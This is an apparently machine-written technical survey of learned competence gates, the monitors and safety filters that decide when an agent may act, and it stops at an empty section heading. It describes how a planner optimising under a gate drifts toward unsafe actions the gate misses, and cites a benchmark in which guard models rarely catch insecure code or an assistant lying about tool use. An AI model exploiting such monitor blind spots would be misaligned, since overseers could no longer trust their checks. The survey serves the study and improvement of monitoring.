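# Learned competence gates: using a model of where an agent can be trusted to decide when it may act

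## What a competence gate is and how it can be wrong

A competence gate is a learned component that decides whether an automated agent may carry out each action it proposes. The gate scores each situation or proposed action, and the agent acts if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the agent stops, a more cautious controller takes over, or the system requests help from a person. Researchers have built these gates for self-driving cars, robot arms, runway detection and image classification, under names that include safety filter, runtime monitor, rejector and failure predictor. The common premise is that no learned agent is reliable everywhere, but a separate model can learn where it is.

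### The parts of a gate

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a number called the reward, which depends on the state and the action. A policy is the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions.

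*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) gives an example. The state is everything relevant about the road, including the lanes, other cars and pedestrians. The policy receives only an image from a front-facing camera, and outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1 and whether to brake. A run earns a reward of 1 if the car doesn't crash and 0 if it does. Zhang and Cho trained the policy in a racing simulator by imitation, meaning it learned to copy a reference driver. The reference driver was a hand-written controller in their experiments, but could be a person in practice.

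A well-known weakness of imitation is that a small steering error brings the car into a position that the reference driver never gets into. The training data hold no example of what to do there, so the policy's behaviour becomes unpredictable. Zhang and Cho addressed this with an early learned gate on an agent, which they called a safety policy. It predicts whether the learner's steering would differ from the reference driver's by more than a fixed amount. If so, the reference driver takes over; otherwise the learner drives. The gate makes this prediction without consulting the reference driver, which matters when the driver is a person whose time is expensive.

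Written out in general, the guarded policy $\pi$ observes a state $s$ and proposes an action $\pi(s)$. A learned function $g$ scores the proposal, with higher scores for more trustworthy ones. The designer sets a threshold $\tau$. The decision compares score and threshold, and a fallback $\pi_{\text{fb}}$ supplies the action when the comparison fails:

$$
a = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } g(s, \pi(s)) \ge \tau \\ \pi_{\text{fb}}(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
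$$

Some gates score only the state, not the action. Others use a score that rises with danger, which reverses the inequality.

The gate's accepting set is an estimate of the policy's competence region, the set of situations and actions in which the policy's behaviour is acceptable. What counts as acceptable depends on the evaluator's standard. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of it if it is to perform tasks to a desired standard. A delivery robot that drops one parcel in fifty may be competent to deliver newspapers but not glassware. Somebody therefore has to choose the standard before using data to estimate where the competence region ends.

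Control engineers use the same accept-or-replace rule without a learned score. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such method, model predictive shielding, which simulates the ordinary policy acting for one control interval and a backup policy then taking over. The ordinary policy may act only if that whole trajectory stays inside the safe set and ends in a region where the backup can hold the system indefinitely. If the model of the dynamics is correct, this check provides a guarantee that a learned score lacks. It still stops harmless actions, because the ordinary policy might have stayed safe even where the backup would fail. A related method called gatekeeper searches for the latest moment at which switching to the backup would still work. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the ordinary policy act wherever model predictive shielding does,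 and sometimes in other states too.

### From the reject option to the acting agent

Models that can decline to answer are much older than deep learning. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to papers that Chow and Hellman published in 1970, with precursors in the 1950s. Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of $c$ to an abstention. If $p$ is the probability that the correct label is positive, the classifier should answer "positive" when $p > 1 - c$, answer "negative" when $p < c$, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the classifier should answer "positive" whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed 0.8. A rejector therefore only needs to determine which side of each threshold $p$ falls on, not its exact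 value.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model has not captured the relation between input and answer, either because the classes overlap there or because the model is too simple. Novelty rejection covers inputs that are too different from the training data. A stand-alone rejector, which decides whether to abstain before the input reaches the predictor, typically handles only novelty because it has no information about the predictor's mistakes. A rejector that uses the predictor's output can handle ambiguity too.

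Most work on gates also distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome would have no epistemic uncertainty, even about a coin toss. Many gates try to measure epistemic uncertainty, on the theory that a policy should not act in situations where its training was insufficient.

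Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in different ways, and the definitions can conflict. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a belief split evenly between two extreme hypotheses, for instance that a coin always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but low if it means the number of surviving hypotheses, because only two remain. A third school measures it by how well the training data support the prediction.

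More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that in some cases no amount of data from the deployment distribution removes the uncertainty, while a single observation obtained in a different way removes all of it. A rough analogy is a robot that has only driven on dry floors. Another million kilometres on dry floors will not show how it brakes on wet ones, but one test on a wet floor might.

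The reject option is more complicated for agents than for classifiers because an agent's action changes the next state, whereas declining to label one image doesn't change the next image. The policy and the gate therefore together determine which situations the agent encounters. Zhang and Cho retrained their safety policy after every update of the driving policy because the states that are difficult for the latest policy may not be the ones that were difficult for the previous one.

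### Familiar, predictable and safe

A situation may resemble the training data, be one where a model predicts accurately, or be safe to act in. People who build gates often measure one of these properties and hope that it implies another. The properties tend to occur together, which is why gates work at all, but each can occur without the others.

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, tested how well familiarity works as a proxy for accuracy. Domain generalisation means training a classifier on several sources of data and using it on a new one. Nearly everything in the new source is out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the training data, so a gate that refused all unfamiliar inputs would refuse almost everything. Müller and colleagues instead gave each image an incompetence score, such as its distance from the nearest training images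 in the network's internal representation, and accepted the image if its score fell below a threshold set to include 95% of familiar images. They state their premise: "We consider familiarity with the input to be equivalent to competence."

In the introductory example, a classifier trained on art, photographs and sketches was tested on cartoons. It correctly labelled all nine of the most familiar-looking cartoons but only two of the nine least familiar. Over 2,592 combinations of classifier, score and task, accuracy was generally higher inside the accepted region than outside it, but the share of inputs rejected varied enormously. On a set of wildlife-camera photographs, the nearest-neighbour score raised median accuracy by 32 percentage points but accepted only 37% of the images, and accuracy was still 8 points lower than on familiar data. A score based on the classifier's own confidence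 accepted 85% of the images and raised accuracy by 4 points. A user also could not have known in advance where to set the threshold, because measuring how it affects accuracy in the new domain requires labels the user doesn't have.

Familiarity is thus evidence of competence, but sometimes weak evidence, even when unfamiliar inputs are detected perfectly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector, and tested it on two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Where the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, all its answers on them were wrong, yet the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The network made the remaining errors on familiar images. When the images were unfamiliar because of changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, the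 detector missed more errors and also rejected correct answers. One moderate brightening cut a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that rejected every brightened image would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues propose judging a monitor by the model's scope, the set of inputs on which that model is correct. If engineers replace the network, the scope changes even though the training data do not. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between scope and training data to a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It also adds a third kind of monitor, which checks whether the aircraft is within the system's intended operating conditions.

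A gate for an agent has to assess safety separately from familiarity. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the motion was very unlikely given the training data, but the pole stayed up. A gate that measured familiarity would have shut down the controller even though it was still balancing the pole.

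Cases in which a single property holds are not hard to find:

- **Familiar, but neither predicted accurately nor safe.** One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 images on which it trained. No input could be more familiar, and a vehicle that acted on such an answer could do harm.
- **Predicted accurately, but neither familiar nor safe.** Lin and colleagues added noise to the laser range readings of a simulated car, which its controller had not met in training. A model that forecast the car's path predicted 79% of the coming collisions, and 97% of its alarms were correct. The forecaster had the car's true position and speed, so the noise affected it only through the way the car drove.
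- **Safe, but neither familiar nor predicted accurately.** In a racing simulation, the same team put up to five other cars on a track where training had involved one. Some 29% of the alarms from the plain forecast were false: the model predicted that the car would come too close to another, and it did not.

In robot manipulation, this confusion can cause many false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared failure predictors on tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a rope, and included successful attempts in unfamiliar settings. One predictor that measured only the distance from familiar observations passed 24% of the successful attempts and raised an alarm on the rest.

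### False accepts and false blocks

A gate can err by letting through an unacceptable action (a false accept) or by stopping an acceptable one (a false block). If a policy proposes 10,000 actions, of which 2% are unacceptable, a gate that catches 90% of the unacceptable ones and blocks 5% of the acceptable ones will make 20 false accepts and 490 false blocks.

| | Gate accepts | Gate blocks | Total |
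|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Safe proposals | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

The gate lets through 20 unsafe actions, about 0.21% of the 9,330 it accepts, compared with 2% without the gate. It also blocks 490 safe actions, which make up almost three quarters of all blocks. An operator who has to respond to every block may well stop taking them seriously.

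In general, if a share $p$ of proposals is unsafe, the gate accepts a share $\beta$ of the unsafe ones and blocks a share $\varphi$ of the safe ones, then the unsafe share of accepted actions is

$$
\frac{p\beta}{p\beta + (1-p)(1-\varphi)}.
$$

All three numbers depend on the proposals used to test the gate. If the policy changes so that 10% of its proposals are unsafe, the unsafe share of accepted actions rises to about 1.2%, even if the gate still catches the same fraction of unsafe proposals. If 2% of proposals are still unsafe but they are of a new kind, and the gate catches only half of them, the share is about 1.1%. Both shares are about five times the share in the original test.

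Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Combining scores involves the same tradeoff. Römer and colleagues used one score for unfamiliar observations and another for scattered, indecisive actions. When an alarm required both scores to be high, their system caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successes. When either score was enough, it caught practically every failure but raised no alarm on only 5% of successes, which is too few for the robot to be useful for most purposes.

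Newer monitors do better in some settings. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a robot policy's internal activations. In one setting, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. But its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun, which is too late for a gate that has to decide before the agent acts. On a physical robot, it raised a false alarm on one of eight successful attempts (13%).

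### Where the proposals come from

A gate's error rates depend on what produces the proposals it receives. The simplest condition is familiar data, where the same policy works in the same kind of environment as in the test. The measured rates then carry over, apart from sampling error. Römer and colleagues calibrated a threshold on successful attempts, which lets them prove a limit on false alarms for new successes by the same policy in familiar settings. The limit does not cover missed failures, because they used no failures in the calibration.

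Under natural shift, conditions change for reasons unrelated to the gate, such as a degraded sensor or a change in the weather. Error rates can then rise or fall. Lin and colleagues' plain forecast caught 40% of collisions in familiar driving, 48% when the car lost five of its laser rays and 79% under heavy noise, although the familiar figure varied so widely between trials that the ordering means little. Because the new situations were not selected for their effect on the gate, engineers can collect a sample of them and measure the error rates again.

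That no longer holds when developers train or select a policy under the gate. Suppose a planner generates a thousand candidate actions, discards those the gate blocks, and carries out the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If unsafe actions tend to have higher predicted rewards, the search will favour those the gate has missed, even though nobody intended it to, and the 0.21% in the worked example will no longer describe what the agent does. Zhang and Cho's driving policy is a milder case of change under a gate, because it learned to copy the reference driver in the situations the gate had blocked and received no reward for getting past the gate.

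Finally, an outside attacker may deliberately look for errors. Guérin and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as imperceptible changes to an image, made so that the network fails with high confidence, and distinguish them from ordinary changes in lighting or weather by their malicious intent. The attacker changes the input and does not need to change the policy. The damage depends on whether the attacker knows the gate exists and on how many attempts the system allows.

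## Density models: keeping the agent near its training data

Some gates accept an action only if the training data contain plenty of similar examples. They use a density model, a learned function $P(s,a)$ that estimates how densely the training data cover action $a$ in state $s$. The gate accepts the action when $P(s,a) \ge c$ for a chosen threshold $c$. Most implementations use the negative logarithm, $E(s,a) = -\log P(s,a)$, which is high where the data are sparse, and accept when $E(s,a) \le -\log c$. These gates compare actions with a fixed dataset, whereas some retraining methods limit how much more likely the new policy is to take an action than the old one was.

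### Density and distance scores

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe two classical scores. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each of the $n$ training points and adds the bumps together:

$$
\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).
$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump, $h$ its width and $d$ the number of dimensions. The method assumes nothing about the overall shape of the data, but it becomes slow and inaccurate when $d$ is large.

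The Mahalanobis distance reduces the training data to a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is

$$
z(x) = (x - \mu)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu).
$$

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary more. If the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, ranking points by this distance is the same as ranking them by density.

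Engineers often calculate distance from the training data in a network's internal representation instead of on raw pixels or text. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fitted a Gaussian to the final-layer activations that a language model produced on safe conversations, then measured how far a new conversation's activations lay from it. But a network can discard distinctions that did not matter in training, so two very different conversations may produce similar activations and receive similar scores.

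A more flexible option is a deep generative model such as a normalising flow, a neural network that can calculate the density of any input. However, these models are known to sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds on photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses, and found that the models assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers. A gate that used this likelihood as its score would be more likely to let the agent act on the house numbers than on the kinds of images it was trained on.

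One explanation is that the densest point of a distribution may look nothing like a typical sample. Take 1,000 independent numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest when all of them are zero, but practically every sample lies about 32 units from that point. A gate that scored inputs by density or by Mahalanobis distance would therefore give its best score to an input that the source almost never produces. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and this test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the directions in which the training data vary least have a disproportionate effect on the likelihood. *Entropic Issues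 in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is worst when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

Researchers have since tried many corrections. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several, including likelihood ratios and adjustments for input complexity, but still treats the problem as a limit on the reliability of likelihood scores. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partially trained flows mostly detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones, so a better fit to the training data does not necessarily make a better gate. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restores the expected order on standard benchmarks without retraining, by perturbing each image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar ones. Most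 of this evidence concerns images with thousands of pixels, whereas the first control experiments described below apply density models to states of only 2 to 12 numbers.

### Why a one-step density gate fails

Even a perfect density model can make a poor gate for an agent, because a familiar action may lead to a situation where every available action is unfamiliar. Suppose the gate blocks any action with density below 0.2. Action A has density 0.5 but leads only to states where the best available action has density 0.01. Action B has density 0.3, and the agent can keep choosing actions with density 0.3 afterwards. A gate that checks only the current action allows both and scores A higher. If the agent takes A, the gate will then block every action available to it.

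*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) identified this problem and proposed a gate that avoids it. Kang's plain-language account of the work, *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (2022), compares the problem to a drone flying towards a tree. If the drone's controller only rules out actions that cause a crash in the next time step, the drone may fly straight on until it is too late to turn. Kang calls such a position irrecoverable, meaning that it is acceptable in itself but makes a later failure unavoidable.

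Planning further ahead helps, but it can still lead the agent away from its training data. Kang and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves along a line of whole numbers, starting at 0, and earns more reward for moving right than left. The data contain 10 steps in each direction. At the left end, they also contain the action of staying put. At the right end, the recorded actions are spread over so many alternatives that each is very rare. A planner that checks 10 steps ahead finds 10 familiar moves to the right and takes the first. From the agent's new position, another 10-step plan to the right would include one of the rare actions at the end, and the data contain no moves back to the left. The same construction works for any planning horizon, even if the planner has perfect models of the data density and the dynamics.

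### Lyapunov density models

The proposed solution, a Lyapunov density model, replaces the density of the current step with the lowest density the agent will have to accept from now on. It is named after Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system can remain near a chosen state.

Assume that taking action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state, $f(s,a)$. A Lyapunov density model (LDM) is a continuous function $G(s,a)$ that meets two conditions:

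1. For every $s$ and $a$, there is a next action $a'$ such that $G(f(s,a), a') \le G(s,a)$.
2. For every $s$ and $a$, $G(s,a) \ge -\log P(s,a)$.

The first condition ensures that the agent can always find a next action that does not raise $G$. The second prevents $G$ from understating how unfamiliar the current step is.

Suppose the gate accepts an action if $G(s,a) \le -\log c$. The first condition ensures that after any accepted action, at least one next action is also acceptable. The second condition ensures that every accepted action has density at least $c$. The agent can therefore stay at or above the density threshold forever, even though the gate only checks one step at a time.

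Many functions meet both conditions, including some that block nearly everything. The least restrictive one has a closed form:

$$
G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \ldots} \; \max_{t \ge 0} \; -\log P(s_t, a_t).
$$

For each possible future, the maximum gives the least familiar step. The minimum then selects the future whose least familiar step is as familiar as possible. In the example above, A has $G = -\log 0.01 \approx 4.61$ and B has $G = -\log 0.3 \approx 1.20$. The threshold is $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$, so the new gate blocks A and accepts B.

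No computer can search every infinite future, so Kang and colleagues calculate $G$ by repeated updates, much as reinforcement learning estimates the long-term reward of an action. They start with $G = E$ and repeatedly apply the backup operator

$$
\mathcal{T}G(s,a) = \max\Big\{ E(s,a),\; \min_{a'} \gamma\, G\big(f(s,a), a'\big) \Big\},
$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can reduce the weight of distant steps. With $\gamma = 1$, one update raises the value of A from 0.69 to 4.61, because that is the value of the best action available afterwards. After $k$ updates, $G$ accounts for $k$ future steps, and with further updates it converges to the closed form.

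In practice, a flow supplies $E$, one neural network represents $G$, and another learns to choose the action that minimises $G$. All three learn from recorded transitions, without known equations of motion or new interaction with the system. Training also penalises low values of $G$ for actions absent from the data, because underestimating $G$ there would let the gate allow actions it is meant to block.

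Learning errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose the density model's log density is wrong by at most $\epsilon_p$ and each update of $G$ has an average fitting error of at most $\epsilon_{\text{ls}}$. If training has run for long enough and the agent takes an accepted action, it can still keep the density at any later time $t$ above a minimum. Kang and colleagues prove a limit that, written in negative logarithms, is

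$$
-\log P(s_t,a_t) \;\le\; \epsilon_p + \gamma^{-t} \left( \log\frac{1}{c} + \frac{e^{\epsilon_p}\, \epsilon_{\text{ls}}\, R}{(1-\gamma)\, c} \right).
$$

The quantity $R$ is the largest factor by which the density can rise along any trajectory. Fitting errors are more harmful when $R$ is large or the threshold $c$ is low. Discounting lowers the guaranteed density even without fitting errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 0.2$, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is only about 0.012. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes this decay under additional conditions, which some stable systems meet. The comparable result for an ordinary density gate needs extra assumptions about smoothness and gives no lower limit on the density beyond the planning horizon.

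Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. A one-legged robot had to hop to a target, a lunar lander had to reach a landing pad, and an insulin controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near a set level. The training sets contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. At each step, the planner generated between 1,024 and 8,000 random actions, discarded those that failed the gate, and took the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. The planner performed best with the LDM on all three tasks, over five random seeds. A plain density gate and a gate based on the variance of five dynamics models both helped, while the planner with no gate rarely succeeded.

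With the loosest threshold, the hopping robot fell over because the planner exploited errors in its model of the dynamics. With an intermediate threshold, which excluded about half of the training data, it hopped to the target. With the strictest threshold, it stood still, which kept it near its training data but got it no closer to the target.

Two features of the experiments complicate the comparison. The planner simulated only one step, so the density gate could not detect dead ends further ahead, and a longer horizon might have narrowed the gap. For the hopper and lander, the researchers also manually assigned a low density to points where an episode had ended early, which gave the LDM some information about failure as well as familiarity.

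The guarantee covers only density. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that being in-distribution "does not necessarily guarantee that the learned models or policies will be accurate". The LDM is also learned, so it can make errors on unfamiliar inputs, as can the policy it constrains.

### In-distribution barrier functions

A filter can use familiarity as a proxy for safety if its training data contain only safe behaviour. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) train a filter only on safe demonstrations, which must contain no crashes and no states from which a crash is unavoidable. If the person who collects the demonstrations judges this correctly, an agent that stays close to them should also stay safe.

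The method borrows from control barrier functions. A barrier function $B(x)$ is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits an action $u$ only if

$$
\dot B(x,u) + \alpha\big(B(x)\big) \ge 0,
$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Deep inside the safe set, $B$ may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. When the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one.

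Learning $B$ requires examples from outside the set, but the demonstrations contain none, so Castañeda and colleagues generate them. They first train a model to predict which actions the demonstrator would take in each state. Then they sample actions to which this model assigns low probability and use a learned dynamics model to simulate each one for a single step. Training raises $B$ on the demonstrated states, lowers it on the simulated ones, and enforces the inequality above for the demonstrated actions. The filter works from camera images, which an encoder compresses into a small internal state.

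The two tests used deliberately simple controllers. One steered a robot straight towards its goal, ignoring an obstacle in the way. The other drove a car straight ahead at 3.5 metres per second in a corridor with four right-angled turns. The table shows the percentage of time spent in collision, which for the robot includes time outside the room. For the density and ensemble filters, it gives the result for the best of three thresholds.

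| Task | No filter | In-distribution barrier | Density filter | Ensemble filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 46.7% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 42.9% |
| Driving | 81.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 78.6% |

The density filter came closest, but only at its strictest threshold, where it altered the controller's commands much more than the barrier function did. The sum of squared changes to the commands was 189 in navigation and 751 in driving, compared with 109 and 278 for the barrier function. The density filter needed these larger changes even though it was given the robot's exact position, which the barrier function had to infer from images.

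If none of 200 randomly sampled actions passed the threshold, the density and ensemble filters carried out the original command unchanged, so some of the collisions may reflect a bad fallback rather than a bad estimate of familiarity. Castañeda and colleagues did not include an LDM in the comparison, so it is unclear which method would do better on these tasks.

The learned barrier function has no guarantee, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points. An exact LDM does have one, and it covers every density threshold at once, while the barrier function learns a single boundary. However, the LDM experiments gave the gate a direct description of the system's state rather than images.

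### How well familiarity scores detect trouble

Other experiments test whether these scores can detect when something goes wrong. They use fixed policies or fixed collections of conversations, so they don't test the detector against deliberate attacks or agents trained to evade it.

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts under normal conditions. The researchers then made the box bigger, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table, or set it moving. Depending on the change, between 12 and 68 of every 100 attempts ended in a critical event, such as the box falling to the floor.

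They compared three detectors. One measured the distance from the nearest training states, and the other two measured errors in predicting future states. All three did well by the usual standard in machine learning, with an average AUROC of about 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

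Haider and colleagues then checked whether the alarms would have been useful. They replayed each attempt that ended in a critical event and found the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented it. With thresholds set to accept 99% of familiar data, the detectors raised an alarm in time for only 52–65% of preventable events on average. They also raised alarms in 81–85% of cases that required no intervention. With the heavy box, the nearest-neighbour detector caught just 10% of preventable events. Haider and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific".

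In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish between states that an agent rarely met in training and familiar states where the environment responds differently to its actions. The heavy box is an example of the second case. A box on a table looks the same whatever it weighs, so a density model of individual states cannot detect the change until the arm moves the box. Prashant and colleagues instead train a model on transitions and score how badly it reconstructs the latest one.

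*OOD-RL-Bench* shows the same pattern over a wider range of faults. Mittag and colleagues trained a policy to land a simulated lunar lander, fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, and tested them on nine faults, with 20 runs for each. They compared scores from faulty and normal runs only at the same time step, because some scores drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong. Under this rule, one detector's AUROC fell from an apparent 0.90 to 0.54.

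The table gives averages over the nine faults for four of the detectors. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal time steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones. The delay is measured at each detector's own threshold, and a missed fault counts as 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |
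| Kernel density | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Statistics over a moving window | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Ensemble prediction error | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |

Kernel density was the best detector of an abrupt shift in the readings (AUROC 0.997) and of a stuck engine control (0.92). But it is poorly suited to a fault that delays the sensor readings by several steps, because each delayed reading is an ordinary state. Even the best detector reached only 0.70 on that fault. The prediction-error detector was slow to trigger largely because its threshold was set at the highest score seen on normal validation data. A gate therefore needs a threshold that triggers in time as well as a good ranking of risky moments. The benchmark covers one policy in one simple environment, so the exact order of the detectors may not carry over to others.

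Feng and colleagues tested similar scores on language models, using a benchmark called MOOD. Developers often place a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations, between a language model and its users. To see how guard models handle unanticipated failures, Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure it left out, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about tool use. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

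With a 9-billion-parameter base model, the guard model alone caught 38.8% of the failures, averaged over the seven kinds. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%, and also adding perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text, raised it to 45.7%. In another family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger that used no familiarity score.

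The results varied widely across categories. The full combination increased the share of jailbreaks caught from 46% to 70%, but it caught less than 1% of the insecure code and less than 3% of either kind of deception about tools. Feng and colleagues attribute these low rates partly to averaging. If an assistant lies about a failed tool call, only a few words in the conversation are unusual, and the ordinary text around them dilutes the perplexity score.

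Adding the Mahalanobis distance also caused false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. The 1% false-alarm rate had applied only to familiar conversations. Adding 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced false alarms to 7.6% without lowering the average recall. This fix needs few examples, but developers can only make it after they have found such conversations and checked that they are harmless.

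## Ensembles: reading disagreement as ignorance

For many gates, the accuracy of a model's predictions about a situation matters more than whether the situation is familiar. One way to estimate that accuracy is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task and compare their predictions. The gate treats predictions that are close together as reliable and lets the agent act, but blocks the action if they are far apart. Researchers call this spread ensemble disagreement and use it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

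### Why separately trained models disagree

Suppose five neural networks learn from the same recorded pushes to predict how far a block slides when a robot pushes it. Each starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order. For a push similar to many in the data, training corrects any network whose prediction is off, so all five predict nearly the same distance. For a push much harder than any in the data, training does not directly constrain the prediction. Each network extrapolates in a way that depends on its starting weights and the order of its data, so the five predictions spread out.

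This explains why ignorance tends to cause disagreement, but a gate relies on the reverse inference, from agreement to accuracy. Write the prediction of network $i$ as

$$
f_i(x) = y(x) + b(x) + e_i(x),
$$

where $y$ is the true answer, $b$ is the error that all the networks share, and $e_i$ is the error particular to network $i$. Adding the same $b$ to every prediction does not change the distances between them, so disagreement depends only on the $e_i$. Low disagreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the shared error is small. If each network's total error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected sample variance of the predictions is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the score captures a tenth of the error variance. Adding more networks measures that tenth more precisely but reveals nothing about the rest.

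The table gives made-up predictions for three pushes.

| Push | Five predictions (cm) | True distance (cm) | Error of the average (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the data | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Much harder than in the data | 14, 17, 22, 25, 27 | 19 | 2 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary push, much heavier block | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 2 | 8 | 0.14 |

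A gate that blocks a push when the standard deviation of the networks' predictions exceeds 1 cm stops the hard push, where the average prediction is off by 2 cm. It accepts the push on the heavy block, where the average prediction is off by 8 cm. The networks are all wrong in the same way about the heavy block because it looks like the others and the recorded data contain only light blocks.

Shared errors can also come from a faulty sensor that affected the whole dataset, an image encoder that all the networks use, or a network design too simple for the task. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biased Dreams* that treating agreement as a sign of accuracy assumes the models have enough capacity to represent the real dynamics. Starting the networks from different random weights does little about any of these causes.

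Low disagreement also does not imply that an input is familiar. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks on a toy task in which an agent moves along a line in steps of varying size. The ensemble often classed unfamiliar combinations of position and step as familiar. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble's failure to separate a lack of data from randomness in the world. A simpler possible explanation is that the networks learned to add the step to the position, which is an easy rule to learn. They would then have agreed on unfamiliar combinations because their predictions were correct, and a gate would have had no reason to block those steps.

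### MOReL: ending simulated runs where the models disagree

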